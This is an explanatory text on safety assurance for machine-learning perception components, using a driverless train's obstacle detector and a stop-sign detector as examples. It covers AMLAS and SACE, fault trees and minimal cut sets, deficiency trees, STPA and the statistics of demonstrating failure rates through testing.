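AMLAS assumes that the earlier safety analysis assigned the right requirements to the component. If that analysis left out people standing beside the track, a team could complete all six AMLAS stages without finding the omission. Paterson and colleagues therefore advise combining AMLAS with a method for the whole system, such as SACE or ISO 21448.

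They illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign, enters a junction and causes a collision. Analysts would first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They would divide this by the number of signs the car meets over that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision logic then determine how many images the detector has to find the sign in. The car's speed and worst braking performance determine how early it must do so.

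The resulting requirement is that the detector find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images in which a sign is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per image and errors in position to 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the steps in between, so a reader can follow the reasoning behind the 95% figure but cannot check it.

The second stage turns all three into a single requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many of the real signs the model finds with how many of its reports are correct, across all thresholds. Another requirement is that the model reach the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

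The third stage sets requirements for the data. For example, every road sign in the images must be one found on British roads. The example data come from Germany, so the team must find and remove irrelevant signs. The data also include too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate models and choose one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections.

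For verification, the team adds difficult images, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. It also increases simulated fog step by step until the model's score falls below 0.90. In an illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5 on the fog model's scale. If fog on the road always stays below that level, the team can argue that the model is robust enough. The team would still have to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility.

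At the deployment stage, the team has to repeat the tests on the car's own hardware. The car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights with less precision, so the deployed model differs slightly from the one that passed the tests.

### A gap in the chain

The translation in the second stage does not fully work. A model that finds 90% of stop signs with no false reports, but misses the other 10% at every threshold, has an average precision of 0.90 on the usual definition. It meets the requirement on the model but misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows.

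Paterson and colleagues recognise that the developers must justify the threshold. For errors in position, they propose showing that a result bad enough to violate the model requirement would also violate the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case must show the reverse, that a model which meets its requirement will also stay within the limit. Otherwise the model could pass the test and the car could still place the sign in the wrong lane. It would be simpler to give the model three requirements, one for each requirement on the component.

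The wording "95% of images" can also be read in two ways. It could mean that the detector must find each sign in 95% of the images that show it, or that it must succeed in 95% of all images taken together, which would allow it to miss one sign in twenty in every image that shows it. The car would brake in time under the first reading, but under the second it might drive through a junction without slowing down.

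For the train, developers could avoid this by counting approaches instead of images. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, needs 400 metres to stop and has a camera that can make out a person at 600 metres. It covers the 200 metres in between in ten seconds, so at ten images a second the network has 100 chances. If the filter reports an obstacle after five detections, the chain from the hazard to the evidence becomes:

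| Level | Claim or result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The detector reports a clear track when a person is on it |
| Target for the detector | It misses at most 1% of people |
| Share for the network | Its weaknesses account for at most 0.6% |
| Requirement on the network | In at least 99.4% of approaches, it detects the person in five or more of the 100 images |
| Test result | It fails to do so in 20 of 5,000 recorded approaches, or 0.4% |

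The result supports the claim as long as the recordings resemble conditions on the line and the team accounts for chance variation. The team also has to check whether the 20 failures share a condition such as fog.

### Adelard's templates: dividing by requirement

Bloomfield and colleagues replace the claim that a system is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets its safety requirements, both when it enters service and in the future. The side claim is that these requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Complete means that they cover every hazard the analysis found, and valid means that they reduce the risk to a level that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

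A separate template for the hazard analysis covers whether the team had suitable risk criteria, an appropriate process and competent people, and whether they found all relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. As a basic check, an assessor can see whether the team considered controls for every cause, but this can miss controls that do not belong to any particular cause, such as more reliable parts.

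Bloomfield and colleagues suggest connecting the list of hazards to the evidence with a traceability matrix that maps the requirements to the hazards. If each hazard has a row and each requirement has a column, an empty row means a hazard has no mitigation. A column with many entries shows a mitigation that many hazards share, which is hard to see in a tree with a branch for each hazard.

The disadvantage is that a matrix entry, like "second sensor" in the hazard record, shows a connection but not whether the mitigation works. SACE is stricter, since every hazardous scenario needs its own justification. A team could use the SACE pattern for the argument and a matrix to check it for gaps and shared mitigations.

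### How much practical use supports these methods?

The two system-level methods come with little practical evidence. The SACE guidance uses short examples, such as robots, cars and insulin pumps, and refers to case studies that are still planned. Adelard presented its templates at two workshops with experts from Britain, Germany and the United States. At the time of publication, applying the templates to a specific autonomous vehicle was still the next step.

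AMLAS has a longer record. Paterson and colleagues report that Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with machine learning. Borg's team found it especially important to define the context and the safety requirements, above all in combination with simulation tests. The team also stressed that the work is iterative, since a result at one stage often means returning to an earlier one.

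A wildfire alarm system went through all six stages. Its safety argument centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting one that does not exist. These correspond to the two hazards of the train's detector, and the team had to follow both wildfire hazards through every stage.

These applications show that engineers can complete such an argument for a real component, but they are not evidence that systems with an AMLAS safety case have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues leave some basic questions open, including how to define precise measures for a model's safety requirements and how to justify that the data are good enough for safety. The stop sign example shows that leaving the first question open can undermine an argument that looks complete.

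### When the model's task is not narrowly defined

An obstacle detector has a narrow task, and an engineer can say what the correct answer is. Defining a correct answer is harder for a general-purpose model that describes camera images in words or controls the train directly. Paterson and colleagues concentrate on conventional models trained with labelled examples rather than generative ones such as large language models.

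The upper part of the argument would still hold after the change. "The train carries on with a person on the track" is a hazardous scenario whatever kind of software controls the train. SACE defines scenarios by the system's situation and decision, not by its belief, so analysts could keep the same list and the same requirements for the train as a whole.

The lower part is more difficult. If a single model turns images into brake commands, it may not produce a separate report of a person on the track that a team could test. Guidewords such as "less" and "other than" also become much less useful, because they describe deviations from an intended output. For example, a model may correctly describe a scene as "a worker beside the track is waving", but whether that description is good enough depends on whether the train should stop, and the model's specification may not determine that.

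One application of AMLAS suggests how a team can handle a less clearly defined task. The system recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Even doctors are often unsure of the right treatment. The first two stages of AMLAS were a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's recommendations could contribute to them, though they didn't need a complete definition of the best treatment to do so.

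For the train, a team could similarly specify what the model must never do, or restrict it to a fixed question such as "is anything on the track within 600 metres?" The answers would again be right or wrong, and the team could test them on its own recordings. But the data management stage would remain a problem, because a company that buys a general-purpose model usually cannot inspect its training data and so has little basis for claiming that the data were relevant, accurate or complete.

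## What do cut sets show about whether a hazard is covered?

A table with one mitigation per cause, like the one for the missed obstacle, works well when each cause can produce the hazard by itself. But many hazards occur only when several things go wrong together. If the train has a radar as well as a camera, a blind camera does no harm as long as the radar finds the person on the track. Engineers use fault trees to find the dangerous combinations. The smallest of these, called minimal cut sets, then serve as a checklist for the mitigations.

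### From a tree to a list of combinations

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event at the top. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at basic events that need no further division. The levels are connected by OR gates, where any one lower event is enough to cause the upper one, and AND gates, where all the lower events have to occur.

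Tracing direct causes one step at a time is tedious, but it keeps analysts from missing intermediate causes. Suppose an analyst asks why the brakes received no command and answers "the detector reported nothing". This skips the computer between the detector and the brakes, which may have received a report and failed to act on it.

Here is a small tree for a train that brakes if either its camera channel or its radar channel reports an obstacle. A channel is a sensor and the software that interprets its data.

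- The train hits an obstacle if
  - the brake fails, OR
  - both channels miss the obstacle, which requires that
    - the camera channel misses it, through a hardware fault OR a deficiency, AND
    - the radar channel misses it, through a hardware fault OR a deficiency.

The tree covers only cases where there is an obstacle ahead and the train has room to stop. A deficiency is again an insufficiency together with its triggering conditions, such as the network's weakness in detecting low grey shapes, combined with fog.

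Simple algebra turns the tree into a list. Let B stand for a brake failure, H₁ and D₁ for a hardware fault and a deficiency in the camera channel, and H₂ and D₂ for the same events in the radar channel. A plus sign means "or", and multiplication means "and":

collision = B + (H₁ + D₁)(H₂ + D₂)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

collision = B + H₁H₂ + H₁D₂ + D₁H₂ + D₁D₂

Each term is a minimal cut set, so there is one set with a single event and there are four with two events:

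| Minimal cut set | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| B | The brakes do not respond |
| H₁H₂ | The camera is dead and so is the radar |
| H₁D₂ | The camera is dead, and the radar loses a person among reflections from a steel bridge |
| D₁H₂ | The network misses a man in fog, and the radar is dead |
| D₁D₂ | Both devices work, but the network misses the man in fog and the radar loses him among reflections |

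A brake failure together with a dead camera would also cause a collision, but this cut set is not minimal because the brake failure alone is enough. Two rules of this algebra, which don't hold in ordinary arithmetic, remove such redundancies. Requiring an event twice is the same as requiring it once, so AA = A. If A alone is enough, adding "A and B" to the list changes nothing, so A + AB = A.

### Matching the sets with mitigations

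A hazard is covered when every minimal cut set has a mitigation. The mitigation must make at least one event in the set less likely or keep the combination of events from ending in a collision. If a set has only one event, the engineers should change the design so that the event can no longer cause the hazard on its own, or justify accepting it.

Suppose each channel runs a self-test that stops the train when it finds a hardware fault. The camera's self-test covers H₁H₂ and H₁D₂, and the radar's covers H₁H₂ and D₁H₂, which leaves two gaps.

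The brake is one gap. The engineers could add a second, independent brake, which would replace the single failure B with a pair of failures, or they could keep the one brake and justify it with an established code of practice.

The other gap is D₁D₂. A self-test doesn't help because neither device is broken. The team has to improve one of the networks, add a sensor with different weaknesses, or slow the train in the relevant conditions. A company with excellent hardware diagnostics could easily leave this row blank, even though it describes the train's main hazard.

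The list also helps engineers decide which improvements are worthwhile. If they could prevent every brake failure and every miss by the camera channel, no cut set could occur, however poor the radar was. In practice they can only make these events rarer, but the same reasoning shows which improvements address the same cut sets.

Needless braking requires its own tree. The train brakes for a false alarm from either channel, so only OR gates connect the causes to the top event. A hardware fault or a deficiency in either channel is enough to cause it, which gives four cut sets of one event each. A company might accept these cut sets because the harm is usually smaller, but it has to write down that justification.

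### Trees built from components

Four pairs are easy to check by hand. If each channel had ten possible causes of a miss, there would be 100 pairs, and adding a third such channel would make 1,000 triples. Software can compute the list, but people still have to draw the tree and keep it up to date.

In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree. In *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains* (Zeller and Montrone, 2021), a tree's output failure modes are the failures visible to other components, such as "no obstacle reported", and its input failure modes are failures that arrive from elsewhere, such as a frozen image. Between them are the component's internal basic events and the gates that connect everything. Analysts join the small trees the same way engineers connect the components.

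Zeller and Montrone illustrate this with a controller that has two identical processors and one power supply. The controller fails if both processors fail. A processor fails through an internal fault (E₁ or E₂) or through the loss of the supply (P), which gives

controller fails = (E₁ + P)(E₂ + P) = E₁E₂ + P

The two extra terms, E₁P and PE₂, disappear because P alone is enough to cause the failure. If the supply has two batteries and fails only when both do, there are two minimal cut sets: the pair of internal faults and the pair of battery failures. With only one battery, the supply would be a single point of failure for a controller whose important parts all seem to have spares.

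The result depends on P being the same event in both brackets. If an analyst copied the processor's tree, including the supply, and gave the copies different names, the analysis would list a pair of supply failures even though there is only one supply. A component fault tree avoids this error by including the supply once, with two paths leading from it. A component can also have several top events, so one model can cover both a missed obstacle and a needless stop.

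Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared component fault trees with classic ones on two industrial systems, one of which was a display that combined sensor data with satellite positions. They found it easier with component fault trees to see where a design change belonged in the model. They also expect the connections between the trees to uncover mistakes, because a team that discovers how a wrong input could harm its component has to ask the neighbouring team what could cause that input. Duplicating a component's tree to model redundancy is convenient, but they caution against doing it without a precise analysis of common causes.

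They present these findings as experience from examples and concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another. They also found that the classic fault tree generated from the component model was logically correct but hard to understand, which is a practical drawback because authorities often want such a tree.

Neither type of tree can express the order of events or behaviour that depends on the system's state, which is a problem for an obstacle detector. Zeller and Montrone point out this limitation of fault trees and therefore combine them with Markov chains, which are diagrams of a system's states and the rates at which it moves between them. A team that uses only a plain tree has to choose its events carefully. "The network misses a person in one image" is the wrong basic event for the train, because a single miss is usually harmless. "The network fails to report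 the person in time to stop" is better, although the tree then doesn't show how individual misses add up to that failure.

### Adding deficiencies to the tree

A conventional fault tree for the train would contain the brake failure and the hardware faults but not D₁ and D₂. The formula would reduce to B + H₁H₂, so the analysis would show only two of the five minimal cut sets, and the team could cover both completely.

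Zeller's Component Fault and Deficiency Tree closes this gap. It keeps the input and output failure modes, basic events, gates and nested trees of a component fault tree. It adds a set D of deficiencies and a set M, which the conference slides don't define but which presumably stands for measures or mitigations. A deficiency sits at the same level as a basic event and feeds the same gates. In the camera channel, for example, an OR gate could connect a frozen image from the camera, a stuck memory cell that changes a weight, and the network's low scores for people in fog. The cut sets can then include both broken parts and weaknesses in parts that work as built.

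Zeller applied the method to the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and YOLO, a widely used neural network for object detection, detects pedestrians in camera images. A fusion component combines the two sources. The rover's two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, correspond to those of the train's detector.

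The analysis started from a model of the rover's physical architecture in Capella, a systems engineering tool. Zeller added a view to this model in which every component, from the actuators back to the sensors, has its own tree. The cut sets show which failures and deficiencies lead to each hazard. For instance, a child in a thick woollen coat returns only a weak ultrasonic echo, and YOLO might miss the same child in the dark. This combination would contain two deficiencies and no failure.

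Zeller reports that safety specialists and system engineers could work on one model, which kept the analysis consistent with the design. Experts on different components could write their trees separately, at different levels of detail, and reuse them in later projects. These benefits are plausible, but Zeller developed the method and reports them after applying it to a toy vehicle. The case shows that engineers can carry out the analysis, but it does not compare the results with those of another method, so it is unclear whether the trees revealed dangers that a different analysis would have missed. Zeller's slides name a much harder application, the obstacle detector of the safe.trAIn project.

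Three of the open points affect the train directly. When Zeller presented the case in 2023, there was no method for quantifying deficiencies, so the analysis could list dangerous combinations but not estimate how often they would occur. Hazards and their causes can also differ between operating situations. A train entering a station encounters people at the platform edge, while on the open line it is more likely to encounter fallen trees, and covering both makes the model more complicated. Finally, Zeller says it is sometimes more suitable to keep an insufficiency and its trigger as separate elements than to merge them into one deficiency, as with the camera and the radar.

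### When a pair is really a single event

Suppose both channels are weak in heavy rain, because drops blur the camera's image and weaken the radar's echo. The list of cut sets contains the pair D₁D₂, "camera deficiency and radar deficiency". Heavy rain can expose both deficiencies at once, even though the pair seems to require two separate things to go wrong and so looks reassuring.

Now separate each deficiency into its parts. Let I₁ and I₂ stand for the insufficiencies of the two channels and R for heavy rain. Then D₁ = I₁R and D₂ = I₂R, and the pair becomes

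D₁D₂ = I₁R × I₂R = I₁I₂R

The rain counts only once because it is the same rain. The insufficiencies are properties of the released software and hardware, so they are present on every journey. An event that is always true adds no protection when joined to other events by "and", so I₁ and I₂ drop out, leaving only R.

Rain also changes the rest of the list. H₁D₂ becomes H₁R, "the camera is dead and it is raining", which is superfluous if rain is enough by itself. The same applies to D₁H₂. The five minimal cut sets shrink to three:

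collision = B + R + H₁H₂

Heavy rain is therefore a single point of failure. The radar still protects people when the camera breaks in dry weather, but it adds no protection in heavy rain, when the camera is weakest.

The engineers could add a rain gauge that slows the train to a crawl when the rain is too heavy. A collision in the rain would then require two events, heavy rain and a failure of the gauge to report it. But if the gauge is software that estimates the rain from the same blurred camera image, the rain may make it fail too, and heavy rain alone could again cause a collision.

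Separate triggers do not guarantee safety either, because the number of events in a cut set is only a rough guide to how rarely they occur together. Suppose low sun blinds the camera, and the radar fails to detect people among the reflections from a steel bridge. The cut set contains two conditions, "low sun" and "steel bridge". But the bridge is always there, and on clear autumn days the 17:10 train may cross it every time with the sun straight ahead.

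The rain example is deliberately extreme because it assumes that a channel always misses people in heavy rain. A real network would miss only some of them. Rain alone would then not guarantee that both channels miss a person, but it would make both misses more likely at the same time, which a tree of yes-or-no events cannot represent well.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of model for such cases. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which a cause changes the probability of its effect but need not always produce it. The paper's example is a car with two redundant sensors. One has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other with distant objects and dense traffic. Dense traffic also hides objects, so it affects both sensors. A fault tree in the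 style of Zeller's leaves out this link because it treats the four conditions as independent.

They also calculate a counterpart to cut sets by comparing pairs of unfavourable conditions with favourable ones. Dense traffic combined with heavily hidden objects, which affects both sensors, makes a miss by the whole system about 32 times as likely. Objects that are both small and heavily hidden, a pair of conditions that affects only the first sensor, make it about ten times as likely. The figures are invented, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real cars. Finding a shared condition is only the start of an investigation, because the condition may affect one sensor much more than the other. In this example, dense traffic makes a miss more likely almost entirely through its effect on the second sensor, and very little by hiding objects from the first.

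A shared condition can be hard to find when the channels come from different companies. Under *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, a supplier can develop a component without knowing the whole vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) does this for path-planning software. The supplier then documents the component's triggering conditions and the assumptions about its use. For the train, the camera supplier might list "heavy rain" and the radar supplier "more than 25 mm of rain per hour". Only the company that assembles the train sees both lists, and someone there has to notice that the entries overlap.

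The shared cause can also lie in the development process. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, from common-cause failures, which share an underlying source. Either can be a single point of failure. Suppose workers label people in the camera images, and the developers copy these labels to the radar recordings. If the workers overlook crouching people, both networks learn to treat crouching people as background. The networks then share a weakness that weather data would not reveal, even though the sensors use different physics.

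### Does a full checklist show that the risk is small enough?

Zeller concludes that the method allows an analysis "to show that all risks have been mitigated". The PANORover case supports a more modest lesson from the same slide, that cut sets show where mitigations are missing and provide a basis for further reviews.

The stronger one would require a complete tree. Software can find every minimal cut set of a tree, but the tree contains only the causes that the analysts thought of and considered credible. The small tree for the train, for example, leaves out the computer that receives the reports and commands the braking. If this computer fails to act on a report, the train hits the person even though both channels detected him and the brake works. This failure adds a sixth minimal cut set, which may be more serious than any of the four pairs because it contains only one event.

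Zeller's approach would probably have caught this omission. It creates a tree for each component in the architecture model, so a computer without a tree would stand out. But it would not reveal an unknown weakness inside a component. If nobody has discovered that the network mistakes orange work clothes for a signal, nobody can enter that deficiency in the model, and the model looks complete without it.

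Whether a row counts as covered also depends on how finely the analysts divide the events. The entry "camera deficiency" could stand for fog, low sun, crouching people and many other problems. A team that retrains the network on fog images can write a mitigation in the row, although it has done nothing about low sun. If the analysts listed five camera deficiencies and four radar deficiencies separately, the row D₁D₂ would become 20 rows, and the pairs without a mitigation would be visible. The finer list takes much more work, and it still contains only known deficiencies.

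A mitigation can also be too weak or even harmful. Gansch and colleagues give an example with invented data in which an object detector performs better in bright images. Those images mostly come from sunny days, and the good weather helps the detector. An engineer who overlooked the weather might have the software brighten every image before it reaches the network. In the paper's calculation, this raises the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas a shift towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. Either change would count as a mitigation in a checklist.

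A mitigation may address a cut set without being effective enough. A rain gauge that recognises half of all heavy showers counts as a mitigation for the rain cut set, but the train still runs at full speed in the other half. Without a failure rate for each event, nobody can compare the result with a target such as one missed obstacle in a hundred. A complete checklist therefore supports the claim that every known combination has a mitigation, but showing that the mitigations are sufficient requires evidence about each one.

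### Hazards in which nothing fails

Critics make the more fundamental objection that fault trees, which trace accidents to failures inside components, can miss accidents in which every component meets its specification.

Suppose the train detects a person, brakes, and slows to walking pace five metres from him. He is now below the view of the camera and the radar, which point at the track further ahead. Both channels correctly report that the area they cover is clear. The braking computer is designed to end braking when it receives a clear report, so it releases the brake and the train drives on. None of the cut sets has occurred, because the brake works, neither channel has missed anything in the area it covers, and the computer has acted on every report.

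System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain that it treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can come from outside disturbances and failed components, but also from abnormal interactions between components. The analysts first define the accidents that they want to prevent and draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. They then look for unsafe commands, work out how each could arise and derive safety requirements. Four standard questions guide the search for unsafe commands:

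| How a command can be unsafe | The train's brake command |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The train does not brake for a person |
| It is present when it should not be | The train makes an emergency stop for a plastic bag |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The train brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The train releases the brake while the person is still on the track |

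The last row leads to the case of the person below the sensors' view. An analyst who asks how the brake could release too soon has to find out what the computer treats as permission to move and what the detector's report covers.

Zeller's tree could include this as an insufficient specification, since the rule for releasing the brake ignores the area just in front of the train. It would be a deficiency with a single-event cut set, but someone has to think of the deficiency before drawing it. The four questions prompt analysts to consider commands and feedback, while a fault tree starts from an unwanted event and leaves analysts to find its causes.

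STPA has gaps of its own when a system includes machine learning. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply it to such systems. Most examined only the finished system in operation, and just two also modelled its development. All the papers treated a learned component as a single block, so the analysis could trace an unsafe command to a network's missed detection but not to the shortage of images that caused it. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data collection and training and covers the layers inside the network. For example, an instruction to photograph crouching people counts as a command in the data collection loop, and omitting it is unsafe.

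STPA and fault trees can be used together. Gansch and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends both STPA and cause trees, an adaptation of fault trees, along with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an approach that adapts two older methods, fault trees and event trees (diagrams of what can follow from an initial event), to functional insufficiencies. Using STPA and fault trees together is still rare in machine learning, however. Only one of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed combined them.

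The STPA in a German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), produced 103 scenarios. Of these, 55 had a possible link to triggering conditions, and the other 48 mainly involved faults and failures in control units or communication networks. If these results were combined with Zeller's tree, the 55 scenarios would supply candidates for its deficiencies, and the other 48 would mostly supply basic events. The cut sets would then add information that a list of scenarios lacks by showing which causes are dangerous alone and which are dangerous only in combination.

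For the train, the team could add "the computer releases the brake with a person below the sensors' view" to the tree and give it a mitigation, such as keeping the brake on until a sensor at the front bumper or a person in the control centre confirms that the track is clear. The tree would then record the gap and its mitigation, but AND and OR gates cannot represent the order of events that makes the situation dangerous, in which the train detects the person, slows down and then stops detecting them. The team would have to write that sequence as a separate requirement and test it with a dummy on the track.

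## How can a machine-learning component be given a failure rate?

One cut set might be "the network misses a man in fog, and the radar loses him among reflections". To compare it with a target, a team needs to know how often each event occurs. For a hardware part, engineers can count how often similar parts break. But a network does not wear out, and it gives the same score every time it processes the same image, so it is not obvious that it has a failure rate.

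*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why software can have a failure rate. The software's faults are present from the start, but its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random times. The failure rate of a neural network therefore depends on both the network and the conditions in which it operates. The same detector can have different failure rates on a dry plain and in a foggy valley.

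### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly. If the train's detector is right on 99.5% of 20,000 images, the share of demands on which it fails may still differ from 0.5%.

But a demand is a whole approach, and the share of images with errors does not show how the errors are distributed across approaches, as in the stop sign example. Suppose the 20,000 images come from 200 approaches to a person, with 100 images each. The train would have stopped every time if the 100 errors were spread over 100 approaches, but it would have hit someone if they all fell in the same approach.

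Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. In a test set where 95% of the images show an empty track, a detector that always reports a clear track is 95% accurate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) points out that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more critical than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden.

Finally, a benchmark rarely has the same mix of conditions as the line. The mix in real use is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets. Here is an invented profile for the driverless train:

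| Condition | Share of approaches | Approaches in which the detector misses the obstacle | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Night | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Fog | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |

The total is 0.89%, which meets the 1% target, and more than half of it comes from fog. On a line with 15% fog and 60% clear days, the same detector would miss 1.87%. A test set with equal numbers from each condition, which is a common design, would give 3.7%. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that developers normally collect balanced training data because they want the network to perform well on every category.

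### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the team stages approaches that match the operational profile, and the detector finds the obstacle every time. If it fails on each demand with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A bad detector is unlikely to achieve a long clean record. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the team looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

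(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n. The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose true failure probability is above the bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the detector being tested has a failure probability within the bound.

To support the 1% target with 95% confidence, the team needs 299 approaches without a miss, or 473 approaches if the detector misses one obstacle. In 1,000 approaches, the detector could miss at most four obstacles. Ten misses would meet a simple reading of the target, since the estimated miss rate would be exactly 1%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7%.

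The earlier example of 20 failures in 5,000 recorded approaches does better. The estimate is 0.4% and the bound is about 0.58%, just under the network's share of 0.6%, though one or two more failures would have pushed the bound above that share.

An hourly target is much harder to support. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation without a failure, or some 3,400 years. A fleet of 100 trains running around the clock would need 34 years, during which the developers could not change the software.

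For missed obstacles, there is a shortcut. Nearly all of those hours would pass with nothing on the track, so they would reveal nothing about misses. The team can skip them and stage only the demands. The number it needs then depends on how often real demands occur:

| Assumed demand rate | Failure-free demands needed to support 10⁻⁷ misses per hour |
|---|---|
| Two a day | 2.5 million |
| One a month | 41,000 |
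| One a year | 3,400 |
| One in 11.4 years | 299 |

Butler and Finelli found the same effect for software that receives few inputs. They calculated that if the software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to show even an extremely low failure rate. They did not expect this to help much in practice, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer. Staging a person on the track also takes longer than a tenth of a second. Simulation is faster, but the team then needs evidence that the simulated people are as hard to detect as real ones.

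The shortcut does not work for needless stops, because a false alarm can happen at any moment on an empty track, so the team needs hours of data. To support a limit of one needless stop in 10,000 hours, it would need about 30,000 hours without a needless stop, which 100 trains could collect in 12.5 days.

### Which tests count separately

The formula assumes independent tests, which is easy to violate without noticing. Three approaches to a person, at 100 images each, produce 300 images, but successive images show the same person in the same coat and light, a tenth of a second apart. If the network recognises him in one image, it will probably recognise him in the next, so each approach should count as one test. If the detector is right on all 300 images, a team that counted images would claim to have met the 1% target, but three clean tests only support a failure probability below 63%.

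Dong and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first image in which each object is visible. This makes the inputs closer to independent, but it provides little information about a detector that combines many images before reporting anything.

Even whole approaches can be too similar. If the team stages 299 of them on one foggy morning with the same dummy, it learns little about how the component performs with other people or in other conditions. Ideally, each new test should differ in everything that varies in use, including the person, place, weather and season.

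Retraining a network can change all of its weights, and a version that does better in fog may do worse at night, so the 299 clean tests are evidence only about the old version. Butler and Finelli treat every corrected program as a new version even in ordinary software, where a small correction may leave most of the code untouched.

The team can easily replay recorded approaches on the new network. But once developers have used a recording to decide what to improve, the network may do better on that recording than on new approaches. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one gets a clean record by chance. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which misses exactly 1% of obstacles, and puts each through 299 fresh tests. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the team then presents only that version, its clean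 record is weak evidence. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team tested, and the team should set some recordings aside for a single final test.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli considered an aviation system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is too few for a precise estimate. If the system processes ten inputs a second, its probability of failure per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

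Butler and Finelli also examined whether a record of earlier repairs could replace some of the testing. Reliability growth models predict how reliable the latest version of a program is from the failures that developers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this improvement and extended it to the aviation target. They estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

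Using several versions of a program that check one another does not avoid the problem, because their combined failure rate depends on how often they fail together. In a very reliable system, joint failures are also too rare to measure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. If an assessor starts with no preference between failure rates and then observes T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another T hours is

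∫ T·e^(−λT) · e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2

where λ is the unknown failure rate and the integral runs from zero to infinity. A year without a failure therefore justifies an even bet on a second year, and hardly any confidence in the next thousand. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

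According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part states that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument rules out claims such as "10⁻⁹ per hour" for a network when the only evidence is a few million images. It still allows less demanding failure rates for machine learning, such as a target of 1% on demand, which testing can easily demonstrate.

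### Adding justified prior belief to the tests

So far the calculation has used only test results, but an assessor usually also knows something about how the developers built the detector. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and other researchers have developed since 2011, combines such knowledge with the test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate before the tests begin, which few assessors could justify. The conservative version needs only a single statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the detector fails on at most one demand in 1,000".

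Many distributions are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the claim. Let θ be the prior confidence that p is at most ε, and let b be the bound that the team wants to support. In the worst case, a good detector is only just good enough, with p = ε. A bad detector is only just too bad, slightly above b, so the tests are least likely to expose it. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that p is at most b is then at least

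θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

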